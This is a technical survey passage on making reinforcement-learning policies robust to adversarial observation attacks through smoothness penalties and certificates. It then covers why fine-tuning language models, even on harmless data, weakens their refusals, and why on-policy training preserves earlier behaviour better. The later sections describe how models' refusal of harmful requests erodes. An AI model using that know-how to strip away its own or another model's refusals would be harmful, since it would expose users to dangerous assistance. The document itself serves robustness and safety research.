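$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\delta\cdot 2R\;=\;\frac{2R\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues published a similar bound with a slightly different constant, and Andam and colleagues corrected it to the one above. With gamma at 0.99 and R at 1, the correction only raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. Andam and colleagues also proved that δ can be the average change over the states the undisturbed policy visits, rather than the largest change in any state. A penalty can realistically control only the average, because training can only sample visited states.

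This bound is loose, as is the similar one from Bukharin and colleagues. It is informative only if δ is below 1−γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A designer can use the bound to decide what to penalize, but it rarely guarantees a useful return.

### The training step

Zhang and colleagues call their regularizer SA-Reg, for state-adversarial regularizer. With PPO, each round of training has four steps:

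1. Run the current policy and record its observations, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded observation, search everything within the attack budget for the false observation that changes the action distribution most.
3. Measure that change, multiply it by a penalty weight and add it to PPO's usual loss.
4. Adjust the network to lower the combined loss.

Suppose the turning robot's true reading is 0.02 meters and the budget is 0.05, so the search covers readings from −0.03 to 0.07. With alpha at 0.1, the output changes most at −0.03, where the probability of turning left is 0.05, down from 0.88 at the true reading. The penalty pulls the outputs at these two readings together, while the rest of the loss still rewards turning in the correct direction.

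The search can't simply follow the gradient from the true observation, because the change is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. One solution is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step. Ten steps were enough for PPO, but this search can miss the worst observation. The other solution, convex relaxation, computes limits on the outputs over all allowed inputs, much like the verification software that Corsi and colleagues used. It overestimates the change, so the real change is guaranteed to be no larger than the estimate that training reduces.

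Zhang and colleagues also raised the budget gradually, from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of PPO training. Regularization makes training considerably longer for some algorithms. On one graphics card, DQN took about 15 hours to train without SA-Reg, 40 hours with SA-Reg using a gradient search, and 50 hours with SA-Reg using convex relaxation. Once trained, the regularized policy needs no extra computation and receives unaltered observations, unlike a policy behind the run-time filters tested in RoAd-RL.

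### What each penalty protects

Four regularizers recur in this research. With s̃ for a false observation within the budget, their core terms for a stochastic policy are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{SR2L}}&=\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\tilde s}D_J\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big)\Big]\\
\mathcal L_{\text{SA-Reg}}&=\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\tilde s}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big)\Big]\\
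\mathcal L_{\text{RADIAL}}&=-\,\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}}\big[A(s,a)\big]\\
\mathcal L_{\text{WocaR-RL}}&=-\,\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced SR2L to train policies with less data and make them tolerate measurement errors. In physical tasks, similar states usually call for similar actions, so excluding policies whose actions change abruptly between similar states leaves the algorithm fewer policies to search. D_J is the average of the KL divergence in both directions. For a deterministic policy, the penalty is the squared distance between the two actions. The paper also introduced a version for DDPG that smooths the Q-values instead, by penalizing (Q(s,a) − Q(s̃,a))².

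SA-Reg is almost the same for stochastic policies. When PPO chooses actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the KL term is half the squared distance between the two mean actions, divided by the variance. For DQN, Zhang and colleagues penalize something else:

$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\tilde s}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\tilde s,a)-Q(\tilde s,a^*)\big],\,-m\Big\}$$

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in DQN on the true observation. The penalty reaches its minimum once the Q-value of a\* exceeds that of every other action by at least m on every false observation within the budget. The Q-values may still change, as long as the greedy action stays the same.

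Both SR2L and SA-Reg penalize any change of action, whether or not it does harm. If the warehouse cart can pass a pillar equally well on either side, a false reading that makes it switch sides does no harm, but both regularizers still penalize the switch. RADIAL penalizes it very little. It trains against a pessimistic version of the policy, π^wc, which gives good actions the lowest probability an attacker could force and bad actions the highest, and it uses the advantage A to weight each error by how much it reduces the return. For DQN, RADIAL penalizes overlap between the ranges of Q-values that two actions could take under attack.

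WocaR-RL estimates the worst-case advantage, A_wc, which is how good an action is when an attacker disturbs the rest of the run. It favors actions that leave room for error, but the A_wc term does not make the policy's reactions less abrupt.

Andam and colleagues proved that these approaches fit together. For RADIAL and WocaR-RL they derived

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{RADIAL}}}{1-\gamma}+c_1\,\mathbb E_s[D_{TV}],\qquad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{WocaR-RL}}}{1-\gamma}+c_2\,\mathbb E_s[D_{TV}]$$

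where D_TV is the total variation distance between the policy's actions with and without the attack, and the two constants depend on the task. SA-Reg reduces the D_TV term, which RADIAL and WocaR-RL leave uncontrolled when a developer uses them alone. This explains why earlier experiments had kept finding that adding SA-Reg to another method helped.

### Effects on return and on falls

Zhang and colleagues added SA-Reg to several algorithms and attacked the resulting policies. The table shows returns for the simulated Walker robot before any attack and under the strongest attack, with an attack budget of 0.05.

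| Base algorithm | Without SA-Reg | With SA-Reg |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 1,870 → 790 | 4,540 → 1,986 |
| PPO | 4,620 → 914 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| SAC | 4,371 → 1,725 | 4,126 → 3,854 |

The regularizer more than doubled every algorithm's return under attack, and the worst of the three algorithms with it did better than the best without it. The same holds on the Hopper robot, and on Ant for the two algorithms tested there. On Walker, DDPG's regularized policy was also much better without attacks, so part of its gain is unrelated to them. Still, for someone who wants a policy that tolerates false observations, adding the regularizer would have helped more here than switching algorithms.

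In Atari games the effect was even larger. An ordinary DQN policy won Pong 21 to 0 but lost 0 to 21 under attack, while the regularized policy still won 21 to 0. In BankHeist, the attack cut the ordinary policy's score from 1,308 to 56 and the regularized policy's only from 1,235 to 1,232.

Training on attacked observations alone did not achieve this. A DQN policy that was attacked in half of its training frames still lost Pong by 21 points. A PPO policy trained on attacked observations in Hopper barely learned to hop, and its return was 174 even without attacks. The penalty has an advantage because the policy learns the task from accurate observations.

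Falls are a more direct measure of safety than return. On Ant, ordinary DDPG stayed upright in 56 percent of episodes without an attack and in none under attack. With SA-Reg it stayed upright in every episode, attacked or not. Humanoid, a two-legged robot with many more joints, was harder. Ordinary PPO stayed upright in 2 percent of episodes without an attack and in none under attack. Regularized PPO stayed upright in 68 percent without an attack and 34 percent under attack. Each figure comes from 50 episodes.

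### Certificates

Convex relaxation can also produce a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget changes the policy's action at a given observation. For DQN, the software computes an upper limit on how far an attack within the budget could raise each other action's Q-value above the favored action's. If every limit is zero or less, the action cannot change.

Zhang and colleagues could certify every frame their regularized policies encountered in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner. They could certify no frames for ordinary DQN or for a Pong policy trained with SA-Reg and a gradient search. That Pong policy kept its perfect score under attack and may well be robust, but the only evidence is that the attacks they tried failed.

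If every frame of a run is certified, the attacker cannot change that run's score, but the guarantee does not extend to runs that start differently. A few uncertified frames make the worst case much harder to check, because the software would have to follow every possible action at each one. With 20 such frames and two possible actions at each, there are more than a million runs to check.

For robots with continuous actions, some change of action is unavoidable, so a certificate limits the size of the change. On Hopper, where each motor command has a range of width 2, the certificate confined an attacked command to an interval of average width 1.45 for ordinary DDPG and 0.025 for the regularized policy. The regularized policy's return still fell from 3,128 to 1,202 under attack. On a pendulum-balancing task, the regularized policy lost no return, even though its certified width was much larger,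 at 0.79. Tiny errors can apparently make the hopping robot fall, whereas the pendulum tolerates large ones. A tight certificate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one also knows how much error the task allows.

The theoretical bound on lost return is still uninformative for a PPO policy trained with SA-Reg on Hopper. SA-Reg cut the policy's certified KL divergence from 32 to 0.12, which limits the total variation distance to about 0.25 by Pinsker's inequality. The bound becomes informative only when that limit is about 25 times smaller.

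### A test with 2,328 attackers

Because learned attacks are sensitive to their settings, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each regularizer and robot, each with different settings. Of these, 432 used Robust Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy's actions and looks for false observations that lead to bad actions. The other 1,896 used SA-RL and PA-AD, which train a second policy to produce the disturbances. Evaluating each regularizer on each robot took about 1,400 processor-hours.

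All the policies were trained with PPO and used the same small network. The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of the three kinds of attack. The last three rows are the constrained variants (RaC), which adjust the penalty weight during training.

| Regularizer | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
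| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |

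Adding SA-Reg to WocaR-RL or RADIAL raised the return under attack on all three robots, as the theory suggests. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL lost its entire return under attack without SA-Reg and only 8 percent with it. Learning which actions are good under attack helps a policy little if a false observation can change the action it takes.

SA-Reg alone is not reliable either. On Walker2d, its return fell from 6,129 to 401 under attack, lower than the 2,076 that Zhang and colleagues measured for their own PPO policy, also on Walker2d with the same budget. Stronger attacks may explain part of the difference. Policy selection may also contribute, because Andam and colleagues first shortlisted policies by undisturbed return, which could favor a light penalty.

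Measured robustness also depends on the type of attack. RaC-Mono's return on Walker2d was 2,667 under Robust Sarsa but 1,603 under PA-AD, so a developer who tested only with Robust Sarsa would have overestimated its robustness.

Despite the huge number of attackers, each entry in the table describes only one trained policy, the best that Andam and colleagues found after trying various training settings. The results therefore show what careful tuning can achieve, not what a typical training run will produce. Returns varied greatly between episodes. For SA-Reg on Walker2d, the standard deviation under the strongest attack was about 2,100, five times the reported average.

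### Tuning the penalty during training

Developers usually choose the penalty weight λ by trial and error and keep it fixed. If λ is too low, the policy stays fragile, and if it is too high, the policy hardly learns the task. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on the loss and let training adjust λ. They call this family of methods RaC, for robustness as a constraint.

RaC-SA and RaC-Radial tolerate a loss of at most a fraction η of the current return. After each round, they update the weight by

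$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\nu\,(C-\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|)\big\}$$

Here ν is a step size and C is the estimated upper bound on lost return, from the SA-Reg bound in one method and the RADIAL bound in the other. With a return of 5,000 and η at 0.2, the tolerated loss is 1,000, so λ goes up if C is 1,500 and down if C is 600. RaC-Mono instead constrains the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next.

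The bounds contain very large constants, so Andam and colleagues estimated the largest rewards and advantages from recent runs and rescaled the penalty's gradient to match that of the return. They also left out the terms that compare successive policies, which made training more stable but allows the policy to violate the constraint.

One of these methods had the best worst-case return on each robot. On Walker2d, adjusting the weight raised SA-Reg's attacked return from 401 to 3,866 and lowered its undisturbed return only slightly. The results were less encouraging on Hopper, where RaC-SA had a slightly lower attacked return than SA-Reg with a fixed weight (1,074 against 1,129) and an undisturbed return more than a third lower. RaC-Radial had the best attacked return on Hopper, but a lower undisturbed return than plain RADIAL. RaC-Mono did about as well as WocaR-RL plus SA-Reg on Hopper and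 much worse on Walker2d.

In practice, the tolerance doesn't guarantee that losses under attack will stay within it. Both gap-limiting methods used a tolerance of 20 percent on Hopper, but under the strongest attack RaC-SA lost 53 percent of its total reward and RaC-Radial lost 43 percent. These losses aren't strictly comparable to the tolerance, which applies to discounted return during training.

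The developer must still choose the tolerance, η. Under Robust Sarsa attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return was 888 with a 10 percent tolerance, 4,680 with 20 percent and 3,769 with 50 percent. A tolerance is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but a stricter tolerance did not always produce a more robust policy.

### Networks that are smooth by design

A Lipschitz network's architecture enforces smoothness at every observation, whereas a penalty encourages it only at the observations visited during training. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses such a network in SortRL, a policy for tasks with a fixed list of actions.

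Each unit in the network adds an adjustable number to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results by size and computes a weighted sum with fixed weights that add up to no more than 1. None of these operations can increase the largest difference between two sets of inputs. The network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so if no input changes by more than epsilon, no action's score does either.

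This makes certificates very simple. An attacker can lower the leading action's score by at most epsilon and raise a rival's by at most epsilon, so the choice is safe as long as the lead is more than 2 × epsilon. If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.6, no change below 0.15 can reverse their order. An ordinary network could increase its lead by multiplying all its scores by ten, though this would also make it ten times as sensitive, but SortRL cannot scale its scores this way.

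SortRL's network is hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning, so Nie and colleagues first train a normal policy with any algorithm, then train SortRL to copy its actions while increasing the chosen action's lead over the others. The proof of robustness depends only on the architecture and the size of that lead, so the robustness does not come from the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the first policy.

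Other designs are more flexible. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) describes LipsNet as the most representative example. LipsNet calculates how steeply its output is changing and rescales the output to a learned limit, which can differ for each state. But it must do this extra calculation every time it acts, which can be too slow for the small computers on many robots.

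### What smoothness costs

A policy that can never react sharply may be unable to perform its task. Nie and colleagues object to smoothness penalties partly because the penalties can restrict what the network can express. Their own architecture also limits sharp reactions, so it faces the same trade-off.

Andam and colleagues found that adding SA-Reg to WocaR-RL on Walker2d lowered the undisturbed return by 1,603 points and raised the attacked return by 4,259. With those results, the penalty would improve average return only if an attacker disturbed more than about 27 percent of runs. A developer who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes would accept the penalty even if attacks were much rarer.

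Smoothing can also raise undisturbed return. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, SA-Reg raised it from 5,271 to as much as 6,624 for PPO on Humanoid, and from 1,487 to 2,254 for DDPG on Ant. These robots have many sensor readings, and the penalty may have kept the policy from reacting to irrelevant ones. Smoothing is most likely to reduce performance where the best policy's actions change abruptly.

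Kobayashi and Yamanaka tried to keep the benefit without the cost by smoothing only where it is needed. They started from an earlier method, L2C2, which compares the policy's action in a state with its action at random points nearby, roughly as far away as the robot moves in one step. Outside this small region, the policy may behave quite differently. In their tests, though, the original L2C2 hardly smoothed the policy at all, and they found three reasons:

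- L2C2 weights a comparison more heavily the closer the point is, judging distance by the reading that changed most. With 100 readings, at least one nearly always changes by almost the maximum, so almost every comparison got the lowest weight.
- Its measure of the difference between actions cannot exceed 1. When two actions were very different, the measure leveled off and gave the network almost no signal to correct them.
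- It averaged the penalty over all the data, so the few places where the policy reacted most abruptly had little influence.

The new version of the regularizer rescales the distance, replaces the measure with a KL divergence and gives more weight to the largest penalties. With random noise in the observations, it smoothed the policies in all six combinations of three simulated tasks and two algorithms, with 20 random seeds each, and improved performance in five. The trade-off improved, but on a variant of Ant that rewards speed, a heavier penalty still made movement smoother and slower.

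They also tested the method on a real four-legged robot. The smoothed policy used less energy and followed sudden sideways commands at double the usual speed, while the ordinary policy fell over. Nobody attacked the robot's sensors, so the test provides evidence about abrupt commands but not about worst-case observations. The failure of the original L2C2 shows that training with a smoothness penalty can still produce a policy that is hardly any smoother, so developers need to measure the smoothness of the finished policy.

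### Brightness, blur and other natural changes

A regularizer trained against tiny pixel changes might make other changes more harmful. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary DQN policies with versions that used SA-Reg or RADIAL. Instead of computing an attack for each policy, Korkmaz altered the screen in ways that need no knowledge of the policy, such as changing the brightness, rotating the picture slightly or adding compression artifacts. (Korkmaz calls both methods adversarial training, although they add a penalty and do not run the policy under attack.)

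When Korkmaz varied the strength of these changes, the ordinary policies were more robust across a wide range. For example, brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 made a regularized policy fail almost completely but barely affected the ordinary one. Korkmaz concludes that work on certified robustness has produced policies that are less robust overall. The suggested explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas a brightness change affects large areas. Training against adversarial perturbations may leave a policy more exposed to brightness changes.

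The comparison at fixed strengths is less clear. In BankHeist and Pong, most of the changes caused nearly the maximum possible damage to all three kinds of policy, so those results don't show which method is more robust. The clearest difference came from blurring the BankHeist screen, which cut the ordinary policy's performance by 98 percent and the RADIAL policy's by 99 percent, but the SA-Reg policy's by only 0.3 percent.

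Defenders of regularizers can also reply that a guarantee covers only the disturbances in its budget. Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255. If Korkmaz's scale counts the same levels, a shift of 3.1 is already three times that budget. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the regularized policy does worse than the ordinary one under changing light, but that would still be a problem for a developer whose cameras face such conditions. The sensible response is to test for the changes the policy will meet in use. Korkmaz's comparison covers Atari policies trained with a form of DQN, and brightness changes don't affect a policy that reads joint angles.

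### Smooth but unsafe

Smoothness penalties such as SR2L and SA-Reg, and certificates of robustness, concern whether a policy's action stays the same, not whether the action is right. A cart that always takes the short aisle, whatever its sensor reads, is perfectly smooth. Its penalty is zero under both SR2L and SA-Reg, and software could certify that no attack changes its action, but it would still drive into a person in half of all runs.

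Too large a budget can remove a safe reaction. With a budget of 0.1, the cart can act consistently around each of its two sensor readings (0.1 for an empty aisle, 0.9 for an occupied one) and still distinguish them. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could make both situations produce a reading of 0.5. A strong enough penalty then pushes the cart toward doing the same thing in both, and if the reward depends only on deliveries, taking the short aisle earns more.

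A smoothness penalty can preserve good behavior that the policy has learned from something else, such as a safety cost. The developer then has to choose a perturbation budget smaller than the difference between a safe situation and a dangerous one.

That condition is hard to meet for a language model. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a developer could penalize large changes in its answers when the embeddings change slightly. But a harmless request and a dangerous one may differ by a single word, and the model must answer one and refuse the other. A small budget also would not cover a prompt that an attacker writes from scratch. The policies that Andam and colleagues tested had two layers of 64 neurons and took only a handful of physical readings as input, so their results do not show how well such a penalty would work at the scale of a language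 model.

A penalty on the effect of small weight changes would address a different risk, the weakening of refusals by benign fine-tuning.

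## Keeping safe behavior when a model is fine-tuned on a new task

Fine-tuning a language model on a new task, such as answering chemistry questions, often makes it refuse fewer dangerous requests, even when the training data is harmless. Models tend to lose less of their earlier behavior when the new training is on-policy, apparently because on-policy training changes them less. The evidence for this is stronger for general skills than for refusals.

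### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a new task can weaken a model's refusals even though the SFT objective doesn't target them, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. For example, an update that makes the model more likely to answer chemistry questions can also make it more likely to explain how to build a weapon.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training all of a model's weights on only 100 harmless examples damaged its safe behavior. Examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety caused only part of the damage. In one comparison, avoiding them lowered the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 83 to 54 percent.

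*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safe behavior. Safety training may mainly change the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a model that learns to begin every answer helpfully may stop refusing. Refusals may also depend on a small share of the weights. Or the model may tend to revert to what it learned in pretraining, which used far more data than safety training.

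Safety after fine-tuning also depends on the training data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on a cleaned version of Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset, and the models stayed safe. Their answers to harmful prompts averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 when the training data consisted of harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, paired with ordinary answers. Learning to answer these requests also made the models more likely to answer harmful ones. A developer who uses SFT to stop a model from refusing too much should therefore retest it on harmful requests.

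Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, identified directions in a model's internal activity that are associated with refusing, then fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples. Harmful prompts activated those directions less and less, and the directions shifted. Asif and Amiri conclude that general forgetting does not fully explain the loss of refusals. If they are right, a training method that preserves a model's general knowledge may not preserve its refusals equally well.

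### How on-policy training stays near the starting model

Suppose a chemistry question has three possible answers. A is wrong, and B and C are right. In 1,000 samples, the starting model gives A 500 times, B 450 times and C 50 times.

On-policy training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one reinforces the 450 samples of B and the 50 of C. B and C earn the same reward, so ideally their ratio stays at nine to one. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, so if another model wrote them and always used C, C becomes the usual answer.

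| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right, rare) | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| On-policy reweighting | 1% | 89% | 10% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| SFT on examples of C | 1% | 1% | 98% | 2.84 | 3.52 |

Both trained models are right 99 percent of the time, but the SFT model has moved much further from the starting model. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so the table gives both orders. If π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one, KL(π‖π₀) averages over the trained model's answers and KL(π₀‖π) averages over the starting model's.

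SFT can end up close to π₀. If every example used B, KL(π‖π₀) would be only 0.71. Real on-policy training also departs from the ideal in the table, because it takes small steps and reinforces B more often than C. With one adjustable score per answer, it would end with B at about 98 percent and a KL(π‖π₀) of 0.70, which is still close to π₀.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proved a general version of this result. For any distribution q that gives only right answers,

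$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\text{right})\big)-\log\pi(\text{right})$$

The last term does not depend on q, so the closest such distribution is what remains after sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers. Policy-gradient training in effect repeatedly finds this distribution and moves the model toward it. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this process ends at the fully accurate policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). The reward must be 0 or 1, and the available policies must form an exponential family. Neural networks generally do not, so the theorem explains a tendency in language models but does not guarantee that result.

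On-policy training stays close to the starting model, which makes it hard to learn answers that model rarely gives. If C were the only right answer and the starting model gave it once in a million attempts, on-policy training would almost never sample it, so it would have nothing to reinforce. SFT could teach the model C from a few examples.

### Testing whether distance predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use in separate experiments. They also trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can in simulation. On the language tasks, GRPO and SFT used the same prompts. GRPO used only a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty, so its objective did not explicitly penalize moving away from the starting model. For mathematics and chemistry, SFT trained the model to imitate correct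 answers written by larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. A method can appear to cause little forgetting simply because the model has learned little of the new task, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best old-task scores at the same level of new-task accuracy.

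With reinforcement learning, old skills stayed nearly constant as the new one improved, whereas SFT raised accuracy on the new task only by losing old skills. The trade-off was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Increasing model size did not remove it, since SFT showed the same trade-off on chemistry at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so these results apply to safety only if fine-tuning weakens refusals in the same way as other learned behavior.

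To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed far more runs than would be practical with a language model, so they used a small image classifier. It had already learned to recognize items of clothing and to label handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so many different sets of labels were correct, as with chemistry answers. They then trained the classifier further on digits alone, with about 500 runs per method, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

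KL(π₀‖π), measured only on the digits, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the reinforcement learning and SFT runs fell on the same curve. KL(π‖π₀) accounted for 93 percent. Changes in the network's weights accounted for 34 to 58 percent, and changes in its internal activity for at most about 55 percent. In the language models, KL(π₀‖π) accounted for only 71 percent, but it is still useful because a developer can measure it without any data from the old tasks.

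The next test separated the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the distribution it leads to. For each digit, the researchers calculated the correct labeling closest to the starting network and used it as training data for SFT. This version of SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills. SFT can therefore protect old skills as well as on-policy training does, but its training data has to specify a solution close to the starting network, which on-policy training finds by default.

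Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this explained the result. On the chemistry task, a method that sampled from the current model and trained only on its correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO, was trained on right and wrong answers written by other models and behaved much like SFT. The result therefore depended on whether the training answers were sampled from the model itself.

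Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet explained why a large shift on the new task disrupts old skills. Without that explanation, it is hard to say whether refusals should degrade with the size of the shift in the same way.

### Why the samples must stay fresh

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that GRPO forgets less than SFT. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. Their measure of forgetting averages results from two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, with results from other tasks, so a small loss is encouraging but doesn't show that the models still refused harmful requests. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. This again suggests that the sampling provides most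 of the benefit.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. SFT on correct answers sampled from the starting model caused much more forgetting than GRPO did for a similar gain on the new task. In theory, these answers come from exactly the correct distribution nearest the starting model, so training on them should cause very little forgetting.

One possible reason is that a limited set of sampled answers differs from the distribution they came from. Training hard on one sampled answer per prompt can make the model nearly certain of that answer and stop it from giving others that were just as good. The effect of the learning rate fits this explanation. A rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

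Drawing new samples at the start of each pass substantially reduced forgetting. This takes less compute than sampling at every step, as GRPO does, so it is a practical compromise for developers who prefer SFT.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show how SFT can erase old behavior completely. They treat a model's behavior as a mixture, with weight m on the old behavior and 1 − m on the new. If the two do not overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, SFT on new data alone minimizes

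$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_m)=\log\frac{1}{1-m}$$

This is smallest when m is zero, so the old behavior disappears even though the model had learned it perfectly. If a tenth of the training data shows the old behavior, the best value of m becomes 0.1. That supports the common precaution of mixing some safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

The proof that old behavior survives on-policy training assumes a target that explicitly includes that behavior, so the result is partly assumed. The paper's mixture also has no prompts. A real model can learn to answer chemistry questions and still refuse to help with a weapon because the two requests look different, so total collapse is an extreme case.

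Even in such simple models, on-policy training does not always preserve old behavior better. When Chen and colleagues represented a policy as a curve with a single peak, both methods had to move that peak toward the new task. SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behavior, and reinforcement learning lost 0.70. When the policy had a separate peak for the new task, SFT lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the second case because they already have many distinct behaviors.

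### Harmfulness before and after training

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a final number or running code. The paper compares six RLVR models and two SFT models, all based on Qwen 2.5, with the models they started from.

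The tests used 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, including 1,000 from BeaverTails. One automated judge scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another, from the HarmBench benchmark, classified each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the average change, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Change in harmfulness score | Change in share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
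| RLVR | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | −3.2 points (−4.1 to −2.3) |
| SFT | +0.83 (0.78 to 0.87) | +24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7) |

The difference is large, but the training was not matched. Both SFT models have 32 billion parameters, while five of the six RLVR models have 7 billion. The fairest comparison is between the three 32B models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and were trained on mathematics. The first five rows of the table show the share of answers that the HarmBench judge rated harmful, and the last row shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

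| | Starting model | RLVR | SFT (OpenThinker) | SFT (s1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| Hate speech | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Controversial topics | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 30% |
| Physical safety | 16% | 14% | 35% | 29% |
| Harmful questions | 10% | 12% | 33% | 45% |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 13.3% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The SFT models became more harmful on most of the datasets, but they also learned far more mathematics than the RLVR model, which barely improved. The RLVR model may have kept refusing harmful requests because it changed so little. The three models also trained on different data. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal learning by comparing models with equal accuracy on the new task, but nobody has done this for safety.

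The RLVR model's share of harmful answers on BeaverTails also rose by more than half. This rise doesn't show in the average over all six RLVR models. The share rose in four of them, by between 0.6 and 5.8 points, although only the largest rise, in the 32B model, is clearly bigger than the sampling error. It fell by 10 and 25 points in the other two, which both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model had given harmful answers to 63 percent of the prompts before this training, so it had few refusals to lose. Those two results are therefore weak evidence for a company fine-tuning a well-behaved assistant.

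### What the theory of safe rewards assumes

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why RLVR might preserve safety. They assume that each path a model may take through an answer has a fixed chance g of earning the reward and a fixed chance s of being safe. If alpha is the weight on the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each path by w = e^{g/α} and rescales the results to add up to 1. The change in safety is then

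$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

If earning the reward is unrelated to being safe, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. In the example with three answers, suppose C is right but unsafe. Discarding the wrong answers raises C's share from 5 to 10 percent, so unsafe answers become twice as common even though the model has changed as little as possible.

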